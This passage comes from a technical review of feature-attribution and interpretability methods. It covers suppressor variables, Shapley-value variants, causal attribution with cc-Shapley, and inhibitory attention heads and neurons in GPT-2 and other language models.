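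The models learned different things from the three versions. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a model scores a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. The confounded models reached 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced models stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds. An explanation that revealed what a model had learned should therefore have treated the watermark differently for the confounded models than for the balanced ones.

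To test this, the researchers applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without a watermark. They divided the average absolute importance of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average for the whole image, so a value of 1 means that those pixels were as important as the image's average pixel. The table shows the results for integrated gradients on cat images.

| Training images | Watermark present in test image | Watermark absent |
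|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge filter, no model | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The watermark got high importance whether or not it had been informative in training, and an edge filter gave almost the same result without a model. Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure, and whether the training images were confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3%. Test images without a watermark, where training could make little difference, lower the second figure somewhat, but the gap between 1.89 and 1.72 is also small.

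If the watermark had received importance mainly because models used it to cancel noise, it should have received more in the balanced models than in models that had never seen one. It received less. The study is good evidence that an input can have high importance without being associated with the target, but it does not show that suppression is usually the reason in photographs. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow visually salient features, such as bright areas and sharp edges.

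A second experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and its results suggest one mechanism. The pictures looked the same and the models were about as accurate. But with two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, and the same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced models. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from a baseline, which here was zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding and close to it in the reversed one, so the score can change a lot even if the model treats the picture the same way.

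The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the brightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, regardless of how the model had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to changes in lightness only in models for which lightness had predicted the label. All of these results come from one common type of image network, with the methods at their default settings.

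The measure used absolute values, which may have hidden a difference between the models. A watermark that indicates "dog" should push the output mostly in one direction. A model that cancels a watermark might produce positive and negative contributions that largely offset each other within the same area. Adding up absolute values makes these two cases look alike, and Clark and colleagues did not test whether signed totals would have separated them.

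### What a minus sign can mean

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* quotes an example from the original LIME paper, in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor is supposed to use this list to decide whether to trust the model. But "no fatigue" could also get a negative score because the model uses it to correct the information it gets from another symptom, even if fatigue is no more common among people with the flu than among people without it.

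The attribution cannot distinguish these cases, because the same model can produce the same scores in both. Suppose a model computes $x_1 - x_2$. In the original two-input example, $x_2$ is noise. In another data set, $x_1$ could be exposure to a toxin and $x_2$ the dose of a protective drug, with the two independent and the damage equal to their difference. If the inputs average zero, SHAP's usual score for $x_2 = 5$ is −5 in both data sets. The covariance between $x_2$ and the model's output does distinguish them, as the table shows for inputs with variance 1. The last row is the net suppressor from the regression examples.

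| Role of $x_2$ | Weight | Covariance with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that the model subtracts | −1 | 0 |
| Drug that reduces the damage | −1 | −1 |
| Net suppressor | −0.156 | +0.2 |

The net suppressor is the most awkward case for a reader who relies on the sign. The association rule does not exclude it. A method could therefore satisfy the rule and still give above-average values of $x_2$ a negative score, even though those values go with higher outcomes.

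Additive models have the same problem, even though many people consider them easy to interpret. Such a model adds up one curve per input, and an analyst reads each curve as that input's effect. In the two-input example, the curve for $x_2$ would slope downwards although the target does not depend on $x_2$. Clark, Wilming and colleagues extended the pattern approach to additive models in 2025 with PatternGAM. They explain that both methods combine a model of all the inputs with a separate test of each input against the target. If the model uses an input but the separate test finds no relation between that input and the target, the input is a suppressor.

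The right response to a negative score depends on this distinction. The balanced models in the watermark study performed equally well with and without watermarks, so an auditor who "corrected" their use of the watermark would gain nothing and might make them less accurate. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Including race or sex may be desirable if the model uses them only to remove their influence on other inputs, but not necessarily if it treats them as evidence of risk. But a suppressor can mislead someone seeking advice on how to change a decision. A counterfactual explanation may recommend changing the suppressor, which would alter the model's output without changing the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

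A test of association can still miss a real negative effect. Among the factory workers in the regression example, intelligence has no correlation with errors because its direct and indirect effects cancel. The association rule therefore gives intelligence zero credit, as it does verbal ability in the pilot example. Zero credit is reasonable for verbal ability, but for intelligence it hides an effect that a manager could use.

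## The case for judging by what the model uses and by causal structure

The association rule gives the noise reading $x_2$ no credit, although the model subtracts it in every prediction. Some researchers object because they want an explanation to describe the model, and so to include any input that changes the output when it is changed. Others agree that the noise reading deserves no credit, but they think a rule that tests each input alone is too narrow and want to use causal knowledge instead.

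### True to the model or true to the data

A Shapley value depends on how the expected output changes as the inputs become known one after another. The analyst therefore has to decide what to assume about the inputs that are still unknown. If $S$ is the set of known inputs and $\bar S$ the rest, the two usual choices are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] .$$

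The conditional version uses the known inputs to predict the unknown ones. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs from their usual distribution, whatever values the known ones take. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is the correct one. In their example, a model outputs $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, learning $x_2$ before $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and learning it after $x_1$ changes nothing. The conditional version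 averages these two changes and gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25, while the interventional version gives it zero.

Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument about the computer alone. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number the algorithm receives as input. These numbers cause the output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. An analyst can therefore ask what the output would be after setting some of the numbers by hand and leaving the others alone. The analyst can compute this with the interventional version, without any knowledge of the outside world.

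Chen and colleagues called the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", and argued that the choice depends on the application. To illustrate the first, they took a model that predicts loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by interventional score. In a linear model, though, the interventional score is exactly the amount by which this replacement lowers the prediction, so no other ranking could have lowered it faster.

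For the second, they simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes plus noise, using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit over the group. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to find more of them, even if some of the credit goes to genes the model doesn't use.

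The conditional version can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The conditional scores still gave BMI some importance because it correlates with the inputs the model uses. An auditor could use the same method to check whether other inputs still reflect a sensitive attribute that a developer has removed.

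Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe the interventional version as dominant in recent research and in the most commonly used software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast implementation for decision trees, use it by default.

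Neither version satisfies the association rule, since both give the noise reading a negative score in the two-input example. Even an explanation that is "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense can therefore give a suppressor a nonzero score.

### When the disturbance stops matching

An engineer has a practical reason to want the suppressor in the explanation. The subtraction $x_1 - x_2$ works only while both instruments record the same disturbance. Suppose that after deployment the first still records $s + d$, but the second records a different disturbance $d'$, perhaps because someone has moved it. Let $d$ and $d'$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The model then outputs $s + d - d'$, and the variance of its error is

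$$\mathrm{Var}(d - d') = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho) .$$

Using $x_1$ alone would give an error variance of $\sigma^2$, so the subtraction helps only if $\rho$ is above one half. The table uses a variance of 1 for both the signal and the disturbance.

| Correlation between $d$ and $d'$ | Error variance of $x_1 - x_2$ | Correlation of the output with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | 1.00 |
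| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.45 |

A single reading can be far from the signal. If the signal is 2, $d$ is 5 and $d'$ is −5, the output is 12.

In every row, $x_2$ is independent of the signal, so the association rule gives it zero credit even where it does the most damage. The interventional score for $x_2$ shows that the model depends on it before anything fails. Covariances with the output, which Haufe and colleagues use to compute patterns, would become non-zero on the new readings, but only after the mismatch had begun.

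The watermark experiment is consistent with this. Models trained on balanced watermarks performed just as well on images without them because removing the watermark is like setting the disturbance to zero in both instruments. The readings are then $s$ and 0, and subtracting them still gives $s$. The danger comes from a disturbance that changes in only one place, which the experiment did not test. Clark and colleagues warn that a shift in a suppressor can harm a model's performance on new data.

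Their results also suggest that learning to handle the watermark was useful. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half of the test images carried a watermark and 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on images of dogs. The balanced models stayed at about 0.89.

Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In their example, where $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the model adds the two inputs, changing $x_2$ in the real world doesn't change the output, because $x_1$ changes by the opposite amount. The same happens with the two instruments. If the disturbance rises from 5 to 6, the readings become 8 and 6, and the output is still 2. If only the second reading changes to 6, the output falls to 1. The disturbance doesn't affect the output because the model subtracts the second reading, which cancels the disturbance in the first. Janzing and colleagues'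 interventions change one reading at a time, which is the relevant test when an instrument is faulty but not when the disturbance itself increases.

One objection to such interventions is that they test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. A complicated model may respond arbitrarily to these combinations, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' ring-shaped data. The objection is weaker for someone checking robustness, because a broken instrument produces such combinations.

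### What two coins can tell together

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss information that they carry only in combination. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe illustrate this with two independent fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and the target $Y = X_1 X_2$. They define the importance of one coin by itself as $E[Y \mid X_1] - E[Y]$ and state that it is zero. That is a mistake. The average of $Y$ is 1/4, and it is 1/2 when $X_1 = 1$ and 0 when $X_1 = 0$, so

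$$E[Y \mid X_1] - E[Y] = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = \pm\tfrac{1}{4} .$$

Each coin is associated with the product, and the association rule allows credit for both. (The statement would be true of coins worth −1 and +1, because their product depends only on whether they match.)

The objection also holds if exclusive-or replaces the product. Let $Y$ be 1 when exactly one coin is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average of $Y$ is then 1/2 whatever $X_1$ is, and likewise for $X_2$. Neither coin alone carries any information about $Y$, so a strict association rule would give no credit to either, even though together they determine $Y$.

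Relaxing the rule to admit any input that is informative once another is known would let the suppressors back in, because the noise reading $x_2$ also becomes informative about the signal once $x_1$ is known. With exclusive-or, it can even be impossible to distinguish the two cases from the data. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If people leave the switches up or down at random, the four possible combinations of $X_1$, $X_2$ and the light $Y$ are equally common. Now suppose a sender combines a one-bit secret message $Y$ with a random key $X_2$ by exclusive-or and transmits the result, $X_1$. A receiver recovers the message by combining $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way.

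The records and the best model look identical in both cases. But flipping a switch changes the light, while changing the key does not change the message, because the key is a suppressor that only undoes the scrambling. A method that uses only the data and the model must give $X_2$ the same score in both cases. This supports Martin and Haufe's view that telling the cases apart requires causal knowledge.

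### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe's main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U .$$

Here 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes given both measurements is

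$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)}} .$$

For a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate and 3% if the patient ate 60. The larger breakfast accounts for the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. Conditional Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

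Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Conditioning on glucose, which means looking only at patients with a given reading, makes breakfast and diabetes appear related although they are not. Because Martin and Haufe define suppressors through colliders, their suppressors, unlike Horst's, can carry information of their own.

Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the input under study differently from the other inputs, which they call its context. The analyst still observes the input but sets the context by intervention:

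$$I_{\text{do}(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \text{do}(S)] .$$

The notation $\text{do}(S)$ means that an outside intervention fixes the variables in $S$, so their usual causes no longer affect them. The cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context Shapley", averages this quantity over all possible contexts with the standard Shapley weights.

If a doctor fixed a patient's glucose by infusion, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate would reveal nothing about the disease. Carbohydrates therefore get zero credit, both alone and in the context of glucose. Knowing what the patient ate still helps in interpreting the glucose reading. With a known intake of 20, a reading of 125 raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 96%, and glucose gets credit for the whole increase.

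Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives an input zero credit in every context if no open path connects it to the target in the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Conditioning on a collider can open a blocked path, but intervening on the context cannot, because it removes the arrows into the context. cc-Shapley therefore satisfies the association rule as long as every independence in the data follows from the graph. The staircase light is an exception because each switch has an arrow to the light but is independent of it. cc-Shapley scores each switch at plus or minus 1/4, and no method could credit the switches and also obey the strict association rule. With the secret message, cc-Shapley gives the key zero.

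The table compares the versions of Shapley values on the two-input subtraction. It assumes that $x_2$ is the disturbance itself, which acts on $x_1$, and again uses readings of 7 and 5 and variances of 1. One version, from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020), explains the model's output and counts the effects that one input has through another.

| Version | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
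|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +7 | −5 | 2 |
| Conditional | +2.75 | −0.75 | 2 |
| *Causal Shapley Values* | +4.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| *cc-Shapley* | +2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |

Only cc-Shapley gives the suppressor a score of zero, but its scores, unlike those of the other methods, don't add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe accept the mismatch as a consequence of treating an input differently from its context.

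### Experiments with causal context

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight inputs each. For every model, they compared the regression coefficient of one input $X_1$ by itself, with a second input $X_2$ observed, and with $X_2$ set by a simulated intervention. Where $X_2$ acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient of $X_1$ substantially, but intervening on it did not change the coefficient. The definition largely guarantees this result. More informatively, an algorithm inferred each causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear models whose noise is not normally distributed.

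In a second synthetic example, the risk of diabetes rises with BMI, from about 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The model also uses current glucose and average blood sugar, which both depend on diabetes and BMI. Conditional Shapley values wrongly gave high BMI a negative score. The cc-Shapley values were positive, but they were identical to the importance of BMI by itself, because neither blood measurement causes BMI or diabetes. Testing BMI alone would therefore have corrected the error too.

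The real-data test used measurements of proteins that regulate one another in cells to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Taken alone, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, but the positive association remained with cc-Shapley. The causal graph has several colliders between the two proteins, so collider bias plausibly explains the difference. But Martin and Haufe computed the scores on data simulated from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so the test shows that the methods disagree and offers a possible reason, without establishing which is right.

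### The price of a causal graph

To use cc-Shapley, an analyst needs to know the causal graph, and usually has to get it from experts. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. Getting the direction of one arrow wrong can change the conclusion, as in the examples of the switches and the secret message. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, each input has 524,288 possible contexts, and the basic procedure fits two models for each context. Images are harder because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next, so there is no obvious graph.

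Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate causal effects without having the analyst draw a causal graph. They trained a network on simulated tables whose causal effects they knew, so that it could estimate the effects in a new table from the data alone. For each input, FADO estimates how much the target would change if someone moved that input from one standard deviation below its average to one above. On new tables from the same simulators, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 for linear models and 0.74 when hidden variables affected the results. Using each input's correlation with the target as the estimate gave 0.62 and 0.60. But if several causal graphs fit a table equally well, FADO returns an average of the effects they imply, weighted by how common each graph was in training, so its answer depends on the choice of simulators.

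Causal methods also differ in how they score glucose. In cc-Shapley, glucose gets credit because it is evidence of diabetes. FADO is designed to give zero to effects of the target, such as glucose, because changing them does not change the target. A doctor needs the kind of score cc-Shapley gives to make a diagnosis, but the kind FADO gives to choose a treatment.

### Where the views still conflict

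Much of the dispute comes from people using "important" for three different properties. An input may change the model's output, carry information about the target by itself, or cause the target. The table assumes an accurate model that uses only the inputs it needs.

| Input | Moves the output | Informative alone | Causes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Yes | No | No |
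| Blood glucose | Yes | Yes | No |
| One switch of the staircase light | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cause that acts only through another measured input | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is one of Flaxman and colleagues' examples. When a model already has the intermediate variable as an input, the original cause adds little to its predictions, so SHAP gives that cause a low score even though changing it would have a large effect.

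Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve everyone. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model treats sex as evidence about job performance, while a developer may only want a list of the inputs the model needs. The disagreement is sharper when the purpose is to check a model for faults. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations, whereas Haufe and colleagues call the association rule a necessary condition for diagnosing models.

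That condition is reasonable for a reviewer looking for shortcuts, who might otherwise mistake a suppressor for a watermark that reveals the label, but it is too strong for a reviewer checking what happens when an input is wrong. Suppose a patient with a glucose reading of 125 ate 60 units of carbohydrate but reports only 20. The error raises the model's probability of diabetes from 3% to 96%, yet both the association rule and cc-Shapley give carbohydrate intake no credit.

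## Whether inhibitory components do useful work

A component that lowers the correct answer's score might be correcting an error from another part of the model, as the noise reading does in the two-input example. It might also be a by-product of the way a network carries information between layers, which is how Oskin interprets most of the opposing mass. Researchers have studied this question most closely in two attention heads of GPT-2 Small.

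### Two heads that lower the correct name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small solves the Mary-and-John task, in which a sentence names both people and John then gives something to Mary. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The readout, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples and was positive in 99.3% of them.

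The model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Three groups of heads carry out most of this procedure. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

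To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct effect with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to any of the three name movers sharply lowered the readout, but doing it to head 10.7 or 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero) raised it. These two negative name mover heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but write the opposite of what they read. When the researchers passed a name through the heads' weights and reversed the sign of the result, the name's logit was among the five highest 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

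The two heads have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, the readout was 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7 and 4.07 without either. The last figure is higher than the full model's 3.56, as expected from a circuit with no opposition. The intact circuit's readout is 3.10 in the paper's main text but 2.62 in its table of these tests, so removing both heads raised it by either about 1.0 or about 1.5.

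The S-inhibition heads also work by inhibition, but they support the correct answer because they inhibit attention to the wrong name. Removing all four lowers the circuit's readout to 0.24. When the researchers gave these heads outputs that indicated the wrong name and the wrong position, the full model's readout fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Only heads 10.7 and 11.10 are inhibitory in the sense of lowering the readout.

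Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. They also noticed that these heads lowered the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which suggested that the behaviour was not specific to names.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 has one main role across ordinary web text. It works in three steps:

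1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

This explains the Mary-and-John result. The name movers raise "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers it, but not enough to change the model's answer.

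McDougall and colleagues used an attention head's weights to test what it writes and where it attends, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, if the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most. To test attention, they gave the head the output direction of one token, as if the model were predicting it, and compared how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token.

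The second result could arise simply because the head matches similar vectors, since GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at its input and its output. To test this, the researchers replaced the output direction with the model's early representation of the same token. The match was much weaker, so the head responds specifically to predictions.

The head's behavior on real text also matches its weights. In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Sometimes the head most strongly suppressed a closely related token, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". It suppressed function words such as "of" and "the" least.

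### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. To calculate this, they removed everything from the head except the proposed mechanism. At each position, they kept the head's output from only the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those tokens, only the part that lowered that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages.

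They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from their original values, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Dividing by the change from removing the head's direct effect entirely gives

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{stripped}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}} .$$

If removing the head moved the probabilities by 0.010 on average, the stripped version would move them by 0.0023. The 76.9% figure is therefore a share of the head's direct influence on the output, whether good or bad, and not how often the head performs copy suppression. Other measures of the same stripped head give different results.

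| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in probabilities, all text | 76.9% |
| Change in probabilities, the 1% of predictions that the head affects most | 88.1% |
| Average change in the model's loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in the model's loss | 45% |

Loss, the penalty that training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The last two rows differ because the stripped head reproduces most of the average benefit but not the gains and losses on individual predictions.

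Head 10.7 has the highest score, at 76.9%, but many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect under the same kind of restriction. The researchers also explain what head 10.7 writes better than what triggers it. When they recalculated its attention using only the output directions of the candidate tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%.

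### Harmful on one task, helpful overall

A head can lower the right answer's logit on every example of a task and still improve the model. Suppose an earlier word recurs 30% of the time in a certain kind of context, but the early layers give it a probability of 60%. A head that subtracts 1.25 from the word's logit brings the probability down to 30%.

| | Loss when the word recurs | Loss when it does not | Average loss |
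|---|---|---|---|
| Without the head | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With the head | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

A researcher who tested only sentences in which the word recurs would see the first column and conclude that the head was harmful. The Mary-and-John task has this bias, because the correct answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence. The task also measures only the difference between two names' logits, which cannot show whether the model's average probability of 49% for the correct name is too high or too low.

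On web text, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss, mostly through its direct effect on the output. The 5% of predictions it affected most accounted for half of the benefit, and 80% of those they sampled from this group were cases of copy suppression. In one, the head made the model less likely to predict "Adobe" again after "easy-to-guess Adobe", where the next word was "passwords". The average gain is small compared with the model's total loss of about 3, and the head makes almost as many predictions worse as better. Most late heads also make more than a quarter of predictions worse.

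Head 10.7 also makes the model's probabilities less extreme, whereas most heads make them more so. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right, and found that the head reduces it. (One sentence in their appendix implies the opposite, that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their charts and abstract.)

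The head may have formed to correct early layers that copy too readily, rather than to improve calibration. It could also counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which GPT-2 has because it shares its input and output vectors. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which do not share these vectors, so sharing cannot be the whole explanation. In GPT-2 Medium, their attention test identified two of the three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John task.

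### Neurons that lower whole classes of tokens

Individual feed-forward neurons can also be inhibitory. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output directions of all tokens to see which logits it would change. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others unchanged, while suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. One suppression neuron acts on tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another on the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.

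The two types appear at different depths. In five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine to give a better estimate.

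That interpretation fits the copy suppression results, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker because it comes from the neurons' weights and activity, not from measuring the loss without them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) does report a removal test, in which zeroing neurons that recur across separately trained models changed predictions much more than zeroing the others. But the early layers mattered most in that test, and suppression neurons are concentrated in the last layers.

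A neuron can reduce the model's confidence without suppressing any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect on the logits was nearly the same for every token. Because its output vector was large, the final normalisation shrank everything else in the residual stream when they raised the neuron's activity. The probabilities became more even, but the correct token's rank stayed mostly the same. Direct logit attribution would assign this neuron almost no contribution, positive or negative.

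### Two inhibitions in a row

A component that inhibits an inhibitor supports the output. In 2025, Anthropic reported an example in its model Claude, which by default declines to speculate when asked a question and answers only when something inhibits this default. The researchers traced the mechanism through features, which are patterns of internal activity that a second, trained network extracts from the model. Some features represent being unable to answer and are active by default. When a question concerns a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names inhibit the features for being unable to answer.

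A small numerical example shows why the signs matter. Let $E$ be the activity of a feature for a known name, $D$ the activity of the feature for declining, and $R$ the logit of an answer minus the logit of a refusal. Suppose that

$$D = 4 - 3E, \qquad R = 5 - 2D .$$

For an unknown name, $E = 0$, so $D = 4$ and $R = -3$, and the model declines. For a known name with $E = 1$, $D$ falls to 1 and $R$ rises to 3, so the model answers. The effect of recognising the name on $R$ is the product of the two connections, $(-3)\times(-2) = +6$.

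An unsigned graph would show connections of size 3 and 2. It would look the same if the second connection were +2, but then recognising a name would make the model less likely to answer. A reader could not tell which of these opposite mechanisms the model has. In general, a path supports the output if it has an even number of negative connections and opposes it if it has an odd number.

Keeping the signs may not be enough. If the familiar-name features completely inhibit the feature for declining, its activity and contribution are both zero on that prompt, so a graph of active features would omit this middle step. To find it, an analyst would have to compare the prompt with one about an unknown person, or intervene on the features.

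When the researchers altered these features, Claude could act as if it knew things it did not, or as if it did not know things it did. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had reported similar effects with a related method. Directions that represent whether a model recognises an athlete or a film could make it refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. These results support a causal link between recognition and refusal, but they do not by themselves show that the link runs through two inhibitions. The mechanism can also fail, because a name can be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model does not know the answer.

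A neuron's contribution to a token's logit is its activity multiplied by its output weight, so the neuron raises the logit when both are negative. Oskin found that in models with gated feed-forward blocks, a common newer design, nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activity. An analyst who classified these negative components by their output weights alone would get the direction of their effect wrong.

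### The search for dedicated suppressors

If models often decided between candidates by suppressing the wrong ones, some components should act specifically against the losing candidate. Oskin looked for such components in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-3 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and three models trained for the study. For each model, Oskin used a hundred of the paired positions described earlier, which share their last four tokens but lead to different predictions. Oskin could then take the token that won at one position and study it at the other, where it lost.

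The losing token usually kept much of its support. Oskin took the 16 components that pushed hardest for it where it won and measured how much of that push they still supplied where it lost. The table also shows how much a token's logit rose when Oskin removed the eight components that lowered it most. For comparison, Oskin did the same for another of the model's fifty most likely tokens. All figures are medians.

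| Model | Push that the losing token kept | Rise after removal, losing token | Rise after removal, other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 60% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Variant with sigmoid units | 67% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Variant with set-operator units | 73% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 67% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 48% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Oskin's text gives a range of 58 to 73% for the first column, which omits the results for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. In every model, the components' combined contribution to the losing token was still positive in at least 95% of pairs. The token lost because the winning token's support was stronger, by a median of three to five logits.

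Oskin confirmed this by removing components. Removing eight of the winner's supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs, while removing eight of the loser's suppressors made the loser win in only 8 to 26%. Oskin reports that removing those suppressors would have helped other tokens just as much. The opposition to the losing token was also no more concentrated than chance would produce. When Oskin shuffled the signs of the contributions to that token, the share of components needed to reach 90% of the opposing mass changed by no more than about one percentage point.

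### Whether the findings conflict

Oskin's search included GPT-2 Small, which contains head 10.7, but found no dedicated suppressor there. Differences in method could explain this. Oskin counted each neuron and each attention channel as a component, and each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 channels, so removing eight components could take out at most an eighth of head 10.7.

The comparison with another plausible token is also poorly suited to detecting copy suppression, because it tests whether components oppose the losing token specifically, which copy suppression need not do. Head 10.7 lowers any token that the model strongly predicts and that has already appeared in the text, so it may lower the losing token, the other candidate and the winner alike. In GPT-2 Small, removing eight components raised the losing token by 1.6 logits and the other candidate by 1.8. The components therefore opposed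 both tokens considerably, not the losing token in particular.

Medians may also hide the head's effect, because half of its benefit comes from 5% of predictions and it can act only when the suppressed token occurs earlier in the text. A median over a hundred pairs would barely change if a mechanism mattered in only five of them. Suppression neurons raise a similar difficulty, since a neuron that lowers the scores of all years would lower the winning year's score too.

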